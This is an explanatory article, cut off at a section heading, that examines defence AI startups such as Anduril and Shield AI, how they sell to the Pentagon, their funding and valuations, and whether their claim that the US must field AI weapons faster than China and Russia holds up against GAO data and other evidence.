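# Defence AI startups and the pressure to outpace rival states

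## What is a defence AI startup, and how does it sell to a military?

A defence AI startup is a young company whose main business is AI-based weapons, autonomy or battlefield software for armed forces. It is funded mostly by venture capital, which is money that investment funds put into young private companies in return for shares. The best-known are Anduril and Shield AI in the United States and Helsing in Germany. They sell drones, uncrewed jets, and software that combines data from many sensors into one picture of a battlefield. The world's largest military buyer is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which since 2025 has also used the name Department of War. Prime contractors, the large established arms makers such as Lockheed Martin and RTX, still hold most of its big weapons programmes. The startups present themselves as a faster alternative, and argue that their countries must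 get AI weapons into operational use faster than China and Russia do.

### The firms and their products

Palantir, a software company founded in the early 2000s, came before these firms and influenced them. Peter Thiel, a cofounder of PayPal, started it with Alex Karp and others after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to see whether PayPal's software for spotting fraud could also find terrorists. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, describes Palantir's two main products. Foundry combines a customer's scattered databases into one. Gotham, made for defence and intelligence customers, uses AI to help them identify targets and decide which forces and weapons to send. Palantir also supplies the Maven Smart System, which the US Army has used in combat operations to view the battlefield and choose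 potential targets. Palantir is now publicly traded, so it is no longer a startup.

Three of Anduril's five founders, Trae Stephens, Matt Grimm and Brian Schimpf, had worked at Palantir. They started the company in 2017 with Joseph Chen and Palmer Luckey, who had sold the headset maker Oculus to Facebook. Peter Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, was an early backer. *Anduril Industries* (Harrison and Maini, 2026), a profile for a venture investor's research arm, reports that the founders hired lobbyists in Anduril's first week, having learned from Palantir's early years, when that company repeatedly failed to win government work and finally had to sue for its first contracts.

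Anduril's central product is Lattice, a software platform that takes in data from cameras, radars and other sensors, detects and classifies objects, and shows them on one screen. An operator picks a target and a weapon or vehicle to deal with it, and Lattice passes the order on. The company first sold Lattice to the US Department of Homeland Security, in surveillance towers along the Mexican border. More than 300 now stand there, at a cost of around $861 million by Toh and Ayoub's account. Lattice also runs on Anduril's aircraft, including Ghost, a small reconnaissance helicopter drone, and Altius, a family of tube-launched drones. Some versions of Altius are loitering munitions, which circle over an area and destroy themselves when they strike a target. Another aircraft, the FQ-44, is an uncrewed jet for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, in which the US Air Force is buying uncrewed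 aircraft to fly with its crewed fighters.

Shield AI's main product is Hivemind, software that flies an aircraft with no human at the controls. In tests in October 2026, Hivemind followed directions from the pilot of an F-22 fighter and coordinated several uncrewed jets, Osmonbekov reported in *‘If you don’t act now, it will be existential’* (2026). Shield AI is also designing its own jet.

Some of the other firms:

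- Helsing, in Germany, makes battlefield AI software and drones.
- Quantum Systems, also German, makes drones.
- Saronic, in Texas, makes uncrewed surface vessels.
- Saildrone makes uncrewed vessels that watch the sea for the US Navy in places without satellite navigation.
- Applied Intuition supplies self-driving software and works with the US Army on uncrewed ground combat vehicles.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

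These firms sell other products as well as weapons, and few of the weapons are fully autonomous. The usual definitions come from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An example is a drone that flies to an area, recognises a military installation and fires on it without anyone confirming the choice. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. An example is a drone that shows its operator a vehicle and waits for approval before it strikes.

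The difference is whether the software waits for an operator to select the target, so the same airframe can be autonomous or semi-autonomous, and a software update could change which it is. Because of the words "target groups", a weapon would still count as semi-autonomous if an operator selected a column of vehicles and let the weapon choose which one to hit.

### Who pays for development and tests

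The government usually writes a specification and pays a prime contractor to develop a product that meets it, often under a cost-plus contract, which covers the company's costs and adds a fee. Anduril instead tries to pick a military problem, build a product with its own and its investors' money, and then find a buyer. Harrison and Maini put its research and development spending at more than 60% of revenue as of 2025, compared with single-digit percentages at the primes. They admire the company and think it may prove the most important of the more than 500 they have covered. Anduril also does some traditional government-funded development. In 2025, for instance, it took over an Army programme for augmented-reality headsets from Microsoft, whose contract was worth up to $22 billion.

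The order of payment affects testing, which has two main kinds. In developmental testing, the developer and the programme office look for faults and check that the design meets its specification. Engineers might fly a drone over a range and raise the power of a jammer until the radio link fails. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions. An infantry platoon that has taken the normal training course might fly the same drone at night while another unit jams it and hides from it. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing of major systems independently of the programmes that buy them.

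Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays for developmental tests from the start and can follow the results. A startup that funds its own development also pays for its early trials. Anduril, for example, runs an internal test cycle called Project Crucible every six weeks. Self-funding benefits taxpayers because the company finds many faults before the public has spent anything. But the company also chooses the conditions of those trials and keeps the records.

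Assurance depends on those records. It is justified confidence, based on recorded evidence, that a system will do what its makers claim within stated conditions. For example, an army has assurance about a drone's software in desert daylight when logged trials show how often it mistakes a lorry for a tank in those conditions. The same trials provide little evidence of how the software will perform in snow.

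Under US procurement rules, the government's rights to technical data depend largely on who paid for development. The government can generally use and share the data freely if it paid, but its rights are much narrower if the company did. Toh and Ayoub doubt whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check and monitor many of these proprietary systems. They cite a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with Silicon Valley. The unit had asked vendors to fill in worksheets on how they tested and secured their AI, and found that they tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check the answers. The review is four years old, but it covered the information an outside tester would ask for first.

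### From demonstration to contract

Startups often enter the Pentagon through an other transaction agreement, a contract that is exempt from many procurement rules and lets officials buy prototypes quickly. Congress created it as a pilot scheme in 1989 to attract universities and others that did not normally work for the military. A company that signs one need not certify its costs and prices to the government, and may keep more of the intellectual property in what the government pays it to develop. Spending on these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to Toh and Ayoub, who cite the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Most of that money went to prime contractors rather than startups, because the legal definition of a "nontraditional" contractor is so broad that primes frequently qualify.

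Anduril's sale of Next Generation Command and Control to the US Army went through the usual steps. The product is a network that combines a unit's data so that its commanders can decide faster. In March 2025 the Army tried it with a battalion of several hundred soldiers in an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, and Anduril's team took part.

Four months later, the Army gave Anduril $99.6 million under an other transaction agreement to build a prototype for the entire 4th Infantry Division within eleven months (Minadeo, *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype*, 2025). Palantir, Microsoft and four smaller firms joined as partners. The division was to use the prototype as its main command system in an exercise the following summer. Meanwhile, the Army invited other companies to compete to build prototypes for other units.

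In October 2026, the Army awarded Anduril a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion to expand the system's data layer, starting with I Corps, a headquarters above the division, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anduril tender offer would value it near $90 billion*. The Army may spend less than the full amount. It is uncertain whether this is a production contract in the strict sense. A missile enters production when a factory starts making copies of a finished design, but that point is harder to identify for software that the company keeps rewriting.

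US law makes this last step easier. If firms competed to build the prototype and it succeeded, the Pentagon can award the production work without a new competition.

### The gap between prototype and production

Many firms never get from prototype to production, a stretch known in the trade as the valley of death. A prototype agreement pays for a small number of items over a year or so. Large-scale buying normally needs its own line in the defence budget, which the Pentagon has to request and Congress has to approve. That can take a year or two after officers have decided they want the product. A pilot that gets this long-term funding becomes a "program of record", as Palantir's Maven work eventually did. Until then, the company has to pay its engineers and keep a production line ready with little income from the product, and investors cover the difference. If they stop investing before the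 funding arrives, the company can fail even though its product works.

A seller also has to persuade several customers at once. The investor Mina Faltas told Garfinkle (2026), in *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter*, that people wrongly treat the Pentagon as one all-or-nothing buyer, when each part of it needs separate attention. The Pentagon's major weapons programmes also take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to a July 2026 GAO report cited by Osmonbekov, while a typical venture fund runs for ten years. But those are mostly the largest and most complicated programmes, and a small drone should take far less time.

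Money may no longer be the main difficulty for the richest startups. Ali Javaheri, an analyst at PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, argued in *Manufacturing the Arsenal* (2026) that factory capacity now limited defence innovation more than capital or technology did. A firm that can build a few good drones by hand may still have no way to produce them in the thousands.

### Revenue, funding and valuations

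The startups are still much smaller than the prime contractors. According to Toh and Ayoub's analysis of procurement data, Anduril had $912 million in Pentagon revenue in fiscal 2025 and Palantir had $903 million. Lockheed Martin had $76 billion, about 83 times as much as Anduril, and RTX had $35 billion. But Anduril has grown quickly, from $27 million in defence revenue in 2019.

Venture funding has also grown quickly, but estimates of the total vary widely. PitchBook's figure for the third quarter of 2026, cited by both Garfinkle and Osmonbekov, is a record $37.9 billion across 269 deals, up 117.5% on the previous quarter. Dealroom, another data company, counted only $27.1 billion for startups in NATO countries over the first three quarters of 2026 combined, as Defense News reported in *European defense startups to raise record $10.5 billion in 2026, Dealroom forecasts* (2026). The gap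 seems to come mainly from different definitions. PitchBook includes companies whose primary markets are civilian but whose products also have military uses, according to Defense News' *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (2026). Javaheri's *Defense Tech VC Trends* (2026) even lists Nvidia's deal of about $20 billion with the chip designer Groq among the sector's exits, the sales through which investors get their money back.

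| Who counted | 2025 | 2026 | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook | $49.1 billion | $37.9 billion in the third quarter alone | Includes firms with mainly civilian markets |
| CB Insights | $17.9 billion | no figure | Own classification, with some dual-use firms |
| Dealroom | $14.5 billion | $27.1 billion to September | Defence startups in NATO countries |

Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) gave an even lower count, $9.6 billion for 2025 and $14.6 billion for the first five months of 2026. All the counts that cover both years show a steep rise, but they have little else in common.

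A few very large deals probably make up much of PitchBook's record quarter, but neither Garfinkle nor Osmonbekov breaks the total down. The average deal was about $141 million, which doesn't show how unevenly the money was spread. Two public rounds from July 2026, $1.8 billion for Helsing and $1.2 billion for Quantum Systems, would together make up 8% of PitchBook's total. Dealroom gives a direct figure for Europe, attributing more than 85% of the year's venture money for European defence startups to "mega rounds", its term for the very largest raises.

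Valuations are far ahead of sales. Investors valued Anduril at $30.5 billion in June 2025 and $61 billion in May 2026. By October, an offer that let employees sell their shares implied a valuation of about $90 billion (Dina, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*, 2026). *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026) had described talks in July about a higher valuation, but talks are weaker evidence than an open offer. Shield AI announced in November that it was raising $2.5 billion at a valuation of $28.8 billion. Funding rounds in July valued Helsing at about $18 billion and Quantum Systems at about $8 billion (Primary Ignition, *European Defense Startup Funding Races Toward $10.5 Billion Record in 2026*, 2026). Palantir's market value was $324 billion in February 2026, higher than that of four of the five biggest prime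 contractors.

Anduril's $90 billion valuation is roughly a hundred times its Pentagon revenue for fiscal 2025. The ratio to its total current revenue is lower, because the company also sells to Homeland Security and allied governments, and its revenue has probably grown since. Even so, investors at that valuation are counting on sales growing many times over. According to Garfinkle, Anduril cofounder Stephens has called the prices of mid-stage defence startups "completely disconnected from reality". Tyler Sweatt, who runs the defence software firm Second Front Systems, expects the pressure for returns to bring a wave of mergers within six months. Shield AI is already using part of its new funding to buy Echodyne, a radar maker, in a deal worth $5.3 billion.

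## Why do the firms say that speed is a national security need?

Executives at defence AI startups, and at Palantir before them, argue that the Pentagon buys weapons so slowly that it invites attack. Their case depends on deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by making a rival expect it to fail or to cost too much. They have made it in testimony, essays and interviews over several years, and it can be put together as five steps:

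1. A rival is arming fast. In October 2024 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, called China a "peer adversary" and wrote that the West had lost deterrence.
2. AI and cheap drones decide wars. In September 2023 Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told a congressional subcommittee that software was at the core of future weapons and that the country needed small, cheap autonomous systems in large numbers.
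3. Deterrence depends on the weapons that troops already have. Schimpf said that buying such systems now would deter rivals who might otherwise attack before American industry could mobilise. In February 2026 Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said that Russia, China and the United States were all building AI weapons as a deterrent.
4. The Pentagon buys too slowly. In November 2026 Gary Steele, Shield AI's chief executive, complained that "things move slowly" while the technology does not.
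5. So delay is a greater danger than haste, and armed forces must accept more risk. At the same event as Steele, Tyler Sweatt of Second Front Systems said that failing to act now would be "existential in the near future".

The conclusion goes further than the quotations. Sweatt asked for urgency, and none of the five men called for less testing in these statements. Schimpf even wanted the Pentagon to choose between working products in head-to-head trials rather than between written proposals. But Toh and Ayoub argue that the industry's talk of winning and losing wars has contributed to a push for shortcuts in testing as well as in buying. Evidence that the Pentagon should buy faster is often weak evidence that it should accept less proof that a product works.

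### Has the West lost deterrence?

Sankar (2024) wrote in *The Defense Reformation* that the West had "empirically lost deterrence". As evidence, he listed events including Russia's annexation of Crimea, China's militarisation of the Spratly Islands, the war in Ukraine, and more than 300 attacks on US bases, which he attributed to Iran. He also gave the essay to the Senate Armed Services Committee in January 2025.

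In each case somebody used force or seized an advantage despite American power. That is a reason to worry, but the list can't show that faster weapons buying would have prevented any of it. The United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine, so Russia's invasion is weak evidence of whether Russia would attack a country that America had promised to defend. The attacks on US bases are better evidence because American forces were the target. The list also necessarily omits any attacks that deterrence prevented.

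Sankar has since given two versions of the claim. In March 2026 he still said that the US had lost deterrence, according to Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026). In an interview reported by WFMD, a Maryland radio station, during the tensions with Iran, he said the country had "just started to restore deterrence". He credited the operation against Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, the fighting in Iran, and Midnight Hammer, the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Maduro operation reportedly used new software, Anthropic's AI model Claude, but Midnight Hammer relied on B-2 bombers that entered service in the 1990s. If these operations restored some deterrence, older weapons that were bought slowly deserve part of the credit.

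It is unclear whether China and Russia are actually ahead. The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials believed their combat drone programme was behind China's. It also reports that nobody can say clearly which country leads, because budgets are secret and many programmes are still in development.

### Do AI and cheap drones decide wars?

The war in Ukraine is strong evidence that cheap drones work. Ukraine had less money and fewer soldiers and guns than Russia, but held it off partly with hobbyists' racing drones, which eventually killed more people than artillery did. Its remote-controlled boats kept Russia's Black Sea fleet pinned down.

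The evidence for AI is weaker, because people piloted most of these machines. Some of the drones later gained autonomous functions, as did Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition. Schimpf argued that autonomy could save labour, because a manually piloted military drone could need a crew of a dozen, while software could let a few people run many aircraft. That is plausible for large aircraft, but a small racing drone needs far fewer people to begin with, so the saving would be smaller.

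"Decide" is also too strong. Drones helped Ukraine avoid defeat, but in 2026 the war was in its fifth year and neither side had won. The lesson may not apply to Taiwan either, where American forces would fight across a wide stretch of ocean and many of the drones used in Ukraine would lack the range.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, told the paper that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that nobody talks about an electricity arms race. If he is right, an army would gain more from using AI well in many ordinary jobs over many years than from being first with a particular weapon.

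### Does deterrence depend on numbers?

Schimpf (2023) said in *Industry Perspectives on Defense Innovation and Deterrence* that the United States is vulnerable because it relies on small numbers of very advanced ships and aircraft, which its factories cannot replace quickly. An enemy could try to destroy them early and win before the replacements arrived. Thousands of cheaper systems would make that harder, and Schimpf said that Anduril was building ones that industry could produce at scale within 18 to 24 months.

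The Wall Street Journal's *The Business of American Military Deterrence*, an article about Sankar, lists some of the shortages behind this argument. Ukraine has fired more artillery shells in two months than American factories make in a year, and US anti-ship missiles might run out on the eighth day of a war over Taiwan. A $2 million interceptor may have to shoot down a $2,000 drone. These figures support Schimpf's point about quantity, but shells and anti-ship missiles are conventional munitions, and the simplest way to fix a shell shortage is to make more shells, which requires little AI.

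Luckey made a different argument when he compared AI weapons to "mutually assured destruction", the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. Once both sides can do this, extra warheads add little deterrence, and neither side needs to be ahead. If Luckey's comparison holds, the United States should hurry until it can reliably strike back, and could then slow down. But the comparison may not hold, because governments know what a nuclear weapon does and are only beginning to learn what military AI can do.

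Deterrence also depends on what a rival believes, so having more weapons helps deter a rival only if it thinks they will work. Suppose an army fields 1,000 drones and an enemy jammer stops 70% of them. The enemy then has to plan for only 300. If its engineers have already seen the drones fail, it may plan for even fewer.

### How slow is the Pentagon?

The startups' case is strongest on this point. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that the Pentagon's major programmes now take just over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. GAO measures from the start of a programme to initial operational capability, when some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. The headline of Military Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) mistakes this total time for the delay.

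The average is partly a forecast. The 43 programmes that had reached initial operational capability took about 11 years, and the 17 that still had a planned date were expected to take about 12.4 years (149 months). A simple average of all 60 is about 11.4 years, so the headline figure seems to depend mainly on the unfinished programmes. It also leaves out six programmes without a new date, and GAO expects the average to rise.

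GAO, which has no weapons to sell, agrees with the firms that the system is too slow. In December 2026, its *Weapon Systems Acquisition* said that a 12-year wait could not keep pace with the technology. The 12-year figure is a poor guide for small drones, however.

GAO and the firms agree less about the cause. Sankar blames the mergers that followed the Cold War, which he argues cut the Pentagon off from commercial innovation. They reduced more than 75 arms firms to five large prime contractors, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). GAO puts much of the blame on programmes that start before their technology is ready. The Pentagon already has a fast-track route, the middle tier of acquisition, which is meant to deliver a working prototype or usable weapon within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO examined entered it with immature technology.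 Shelby Oakley, who directs this work at GAO, said that was why the Pentagon was not fielding weapons any faster.

The F-15EX fighter took the same route with mature technology and within five years reached full-rate production, when a factory builds at its planned top speed. It was an easy case because it updated a 1970s aircraft, but it suggests that a programme can save more time by waiting for its technology to mature than by starting early. The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster Before the Next War Arrives?* quotes a June 2026 GAO report, which found that the budget process rewards "starting fast", meaning awarding large contracts quickly, more than it rewards delivery.

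None of this shows that testing causes most of the delay. GAO lists poor test results among the reasons for late programmes, along with immature technology and software faults. But a poor result usually means that the test found a problem, and without the test an army would have received a weapon that still had it. Schimpf himself told Congress in 2023 that it had largely solved the difficulty of getting a first contract, and that the remaining difficulty was moving from prototype to production. More money for production would help with that without reducing testing.

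### The F-35 comparison

At the November event, Steele contrasted the 12-year average with Shield AI's planned uncrewed fighter jet, which he expected to go "from conception to first flight" in less than two years. Osmonbekov also compared the jet with Lockheed Martin's F-35, which started development in 2001, flew in 2011, and took 23 years from contract to full-rate production.

One of these periods ends at first flight, which shows that an aircraft can take off, fly and land. The other ends at full-rate production, which comes after years of further tests, weapons trials, design changes and factory work. A fair comparison would use the same milestone for both aircraft.

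The 2011 date is also wrong for this purpose, because it comes from a Lockheed announcement about the first production F-35. A development aircraft had flown in December 2006, a little over five years after the contract, and a 2009 GAO table shows flight testing under way by 2007. An earlier demonstrator, the X-35, flew in 2000, before the development contract.

| Milestone | F-35 | Shield AI's jet |
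|---|---|---|
| Start of development | 2001 | No date given |
| First flight of a development aircraft | December 2006 | Expected within two years of conception |
| First flight of a production aircraft | February 2011 | Not reached |
| About half of flight tests finished | End of 2013 | Not reached |
| Full-rate production | 2024 | Not reached |

So the closest comparison is about five years for the F-35 and less than two for Shield AI's jet, which would still be an impressive difference if the company achieves it. Steele may even understate the difference, because he counts from conception, and the F-35's designers had been working for years before 2001. But the F-35 was much harder to develop, because it carries a pilot and comes in three versions, one of which lands vertically.

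The F-35 first flew less than a quarter of the way through its 23-year development. In 2009 the Pentagon planned to finish 88% of the flight tests by 2013. Late in 2013 the programme's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, expected about half of them to be done, according to Defense Media Network's *Halfway There Twelve Years On the F-35 Must Mature Quickly*. A startup that reaches first flight quickly still has most of this work ahead of it.

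The F-35 is also an odd example of excessive caution, because the programme was slow even though officials planned to buy early. GAO warned in 2009 that the Pentagon might buy 360 of the aircraft, for an estimated $57 billion, before finishing development flight tests.

Anduril's factory in Ohio is better evidence of a startup's speed. It began producing the company's uncrewed jet in March 2026, three months ahead of schedule. Starting production is harder than reaching a first flight, although it doesn't show how well the aircraft will perform in combat.

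### Who is at risk when there is no pilot?

Steele attributed the speed to his company "not putting people's lives at risk every single day". This is partly right. An uncrewed jet needs no ejection seat or oxygen supply. If a test aircraft crashes on an empty range, the company loses money and time, but no pilot is killed, so engineers can try riskier manoeuvres, study the wreckage and fly a changed version sooner. Companies that work this way often treat failed tests as a normal part of development.

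But even with no pilot on board, the jet can hurt range staff and people under its flight path. When it flies in formation with a crewed fighter, a software fault could cause a collision that kills the fighter's pilot. Shield AI's tests with an F-22 pilot in October 2026 were a step towards that kind of flying.

More people are at risk once a military unit uses the weapon. Soldiers may advance because they expect a drone to destroy a gun position, and they are exposed if it fails. Civilians may be near the target. Toh and Ayoub warn that AI can mistakenly mark civilians as targets while missing real threats, and that human operators may not catch the error because they can become too willing to accept the software's recommendations. Steele's point is reasonable for the development flights he was talking about, but it does not support shortening the tests that protect soldiers and civilians.

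Removing the risk to a pilot does not guarantee speed either. The MQ-25 Stingray, an uncrewed aircraft for US Navy carriers, is two and a half years late in reaching initial operational capability. However, landing on a ship is unusually difficult, and a startup might have done better than Boeing, the prime contractor that makes the aircraft.

### Is delay the greater danger?

GAO points out that every month of delay leaves troops with older and less capable equipment. If a working jammer arrives a year late, soldiers it would have saved may die during that year. A fair assessment has to include those deaths as well as the harm an untested system might do.

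Whether fielding a system early is worth the risk depends on the system and on the rival's readiness, so a general claim that speed is essential can't settle it. If a small reconnaissance drone loses its way one time in five, the unit using it loses some cheap aircraft but learns things it would otherwise have missed, so early fielding is probably worthwhile. If a weapon that selects its own targets makes the wrong choice one time in five, it could kill the unit's own soldiers. The rival's readiness matters because a month's delay does much more harm if war is near.

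Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI developers should not decide how much risk is acceptable. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the wartime atomic bomb project who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed a numerical limit for nuclear power of at most about 100 deaths a year for every million people. He believed that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now use the idea of an arms race with China to justify doing both themselves. They point out that Starr did this work during a real arms race with the Soviet Union.

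Their objection is convincing about who should decide but less helpful about what to decide, because Starr's limit was for power stations in peacetime, when no soldiers die because of another year's wait. They also call the military benefits of AI unsubstantiated, a criticism that fits some products better than others.

### What the firms gain from speed

The companies that warn against delay would earn more from faster buying. Osmonbekov reports that the Pentagon has not sped up to match the record investment in defence startups, and that investors want returns. The startups' valuations already reflect expectations of much larger sales, so a long delay could hurt investors even if it did not harm national security.

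The firms also spend more than they used to on influencing the government. Toh and Ayoub give these figures for lobbying:

| Company | Lobbying in 2025 | Compared with 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $11.7 million | Slightly lower |
| RTX | $10.6 million | Slightly lower |
| Palantir | $4.4 million | About double |
| Anduril | $1.7 million | About triple |

This implies that in 2020 Palantir spent roughly $2.2 million on lobbying and Anduril roughly $600,000. The prime contractors still spend far more in total, but less relative to their Pentagon revenue. For every $1,000 of that revenue, Palantir spent nearly $5 and Anduril nearly $2, while Lockheed spent about 15 cents. Some of that gap is natural, since even a small company needs a basic lobbying staff.

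Investors are active in elections too. Marc Andreessen, an early backer of Anduril, and Joe Lonsdale, a cofounder of Palantir, are among those behind Leading the Future, a political fund set up in August 2025 that opposes candidates who want to slow the deployment of AI.

Some executives have taken posts in the Army. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army in September 2025, responsible for its business operations and weapons-buying strategy. He said he would give up his remaining Anduril stock and recuse himself from most matters that affect the company's finances. A few months earlier, the Army had made Sankar a lieutenant colonel in its Reserve, along with executives from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, to advise on AI. The Army says the new officers will have no part in its contracts with private companies.

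These rules deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, an official who steers a contract to a former employer, but they are less suited to general advice. If an adviser persuades the Army to buy more AI and to buy it faster, his company can benefit even if he never handles a contract. That is a reason to treat the advice with caution, but it is not evidence that Obadal or Sankar has done anything improper.

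### Can an interested party be right?

An argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to profit. Shoebridge (2024), in *18 Ways To Leave Your Lover*, acknowledges that Sankar "has a dog in the fight" but still finds his diagnosis of the Pentagon compelling. Opponents of change also have a financial interest, since the prime contractors hold most of the large programmes and earn money from the present system. For example, the F-35 contractor could deliver aircraft up to 60 days late and still collect part of a fee meant to reward on-time delivery.

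The firms' interest makes their statements alone weak evidence, since Anduril and Shield AI would probably call for speed whether or not the country needed it. We can rely on GAO instead for evidence that procurement is slow, and the firms are largely right about that. Their statements offer no comparable independent support for the claim that the Pentagon should accept less proof.

Two kinds of evidence would help settle this. The first is a breakdown of how the 12 years are spent. The case for shorter testing would be strong if finished weapons spent most of that time waiting for test ranges, but shorter testing would save little if the time went on immature technology or waiting for a budget. The second is results, including failures, from trials that the companies neither designed nor ran.

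The terms a company accepts are also informative. A firm confident in a lightly tested drone could agree to a fixed price and replace at its own expense any that fail in the field. It would also be revealing if a startup supported faster buying when a competitor would get the contract.

Some of the firms' claims are predictions that outsiders could check. Schimpf's timeline of 18 to 24 months is hard to check because he didn't say when it began or how many systems would amount to "scale". Steele's two-year figure would be easier to check if Shield AI published the date it conceived the jet.

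## Are China and Russia moving faster?

Whether China and Russia are ahead depends on the measure. China makes far more drones than the United States and has displayed more new types of uncrewed jet. American companies probably have better AI models, and American forces have used AI in combat, while China has not fought a war in over four decades. Russia has fought with drones on a huge scale since 2022, but people still pilot most of them.

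| Measure | Who seems to be ahead | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes shown | China, in new types of uncrewed jet | Good on the number of types, poor on whether they work |
| Systems in service | Unclear | Poor, because governments keep most of it secret |
| Factory capacity | China, for small drones | Good for civilian drones, weaker for military ones |
| Quality of AI models | United States, by 6 to 12 months | Mainly one Pentagon official's claim |
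| Combat experience | Russia with cheap drones, the United States with targeting software | Good |

### The September 2025 parade

At its Victory Day parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, China displayed "wingman" drones, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Chen, in *China Unveils New UCAV, CCA Designs In Victory Day Parade*, counted two new wingman drones and two new uncrewed combat aircraft. Janes (2025) counted seven new types across a broader range of uncrewed aircraft. China seems to have five types of wingman in development and showed four of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft*. DefenseMirror's *Wingman, Air Superiority Drones Debut at China’s V-Day Parade* (2025) noted that the US Air Force had two designs competing in its equivalent programme at the time.

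Aircraft shown in a parade may not be able to fly. The most striking of the new types was a tailless stealth aircraft about as big as China's J-10 fighter. TWZ's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade* (2025) judged that it might already be flyable, or might be a very convincing mock-up. Before the parade, Army Recognition's *New collaborative drones emerge as China’s tool to strengthen interoperability* (2025) had warned that outsiders could not tell which systems were operational, which were prototypes and which were mock-ups. But it also pointed out that China had turned earlier concepts into real aircraft, such as the GJ-11 combat drone, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the new jets as props.

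Even a successful flight would reveal little about the software. Two of the jets looked like copies of the American XQ-58 and Boeing's MQ-28, but an engineer can copy an aircraft's shape from photographs without knowing how its software finds a target.

After the parade, Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for uncrewed combat aircraft was behind China's. They also thought Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian (April 2026), attributed both judgements to three unnamed US defence and intelligence officials. The article first ran in the New York Times, and The Indian Express printed a longer version, so the two count as one source.

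The officials may have seen satellite images or intercepted messages that outsiders can't see. They may also have wanted a bigger budget, which would give them a reason to describe a rival as ahead. "Behind" could refer to designs, test flights or squadrons, and the difference matters a great deal. The officials also made their judgement before production started at Anduril's Ohio factory.

Two unnamed US officials told Frenkel and colleagues that China was developing systems to let dozens of drones coordinate an attack without human input. The public evidence is more limited. A Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison at an air show in Zhuhai in 2016, but only an animated film showed them destroying a missile launcher. Drones can fly in formation by following a programmed route, which is much easier than finding a target that an enemy is trying to hide.

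### China's private and university suppliers

China's leaders want the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to buy more from civilian companies and universities, a policy they call military-civil fusion. If it works, China will have its own version of the American defence startups and be able to draw on a very large commercial technology industry.

The best public evidence comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the report looks closely at the 338 that won two or more. Close to three-quarters of the 338 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. Two-thirds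 of these vendors were founded after 2010. As a group, the nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Some civilian universities without well-documented links to the defence industry also won contracts for products with clear military uses.

Eleven of the top fifteen winners were still state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The label "nontraditional" is also applied loosely, because it depends on what companies publish about themselves. McFaul and colleagues think many companies given it almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. An earlier CSET study of 273 suppliers of AI equipment had similarly found that most were private technology companies founded after 2010.

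These studies are better evidence of who sells to the PLA than of how much it buys. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. That total is less than Anduril's Pentagon revenue for fiscal 2025 alone, but the notices exclude all classified purchases, so they don't show how much China spends on military AI overall. The number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study reports the increase as 16%.

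A companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), reviews more than 9,000 of the PLA's requests for AI-related products from the same two years. The PLA wanted tools to detect American ships and submarines, to help commanders choose targets, and to make and spot deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. These requests are evidence of what the PLA wants, and may well mean that it doesn't yet have what it asks for.

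Many of the PLA's requests gave suppliers only three to six months, but these deadlines don't show that the PLA buys comparable things faster than the United States. Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons among the requests, and most of the budgets were small, so a major American programme, which takes 12 years, is a poor comparison. Anduril's eleven-month prototype agreement for the US Army's command network is a fairer one, though that was still a much bigger job.

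### Factory capacity

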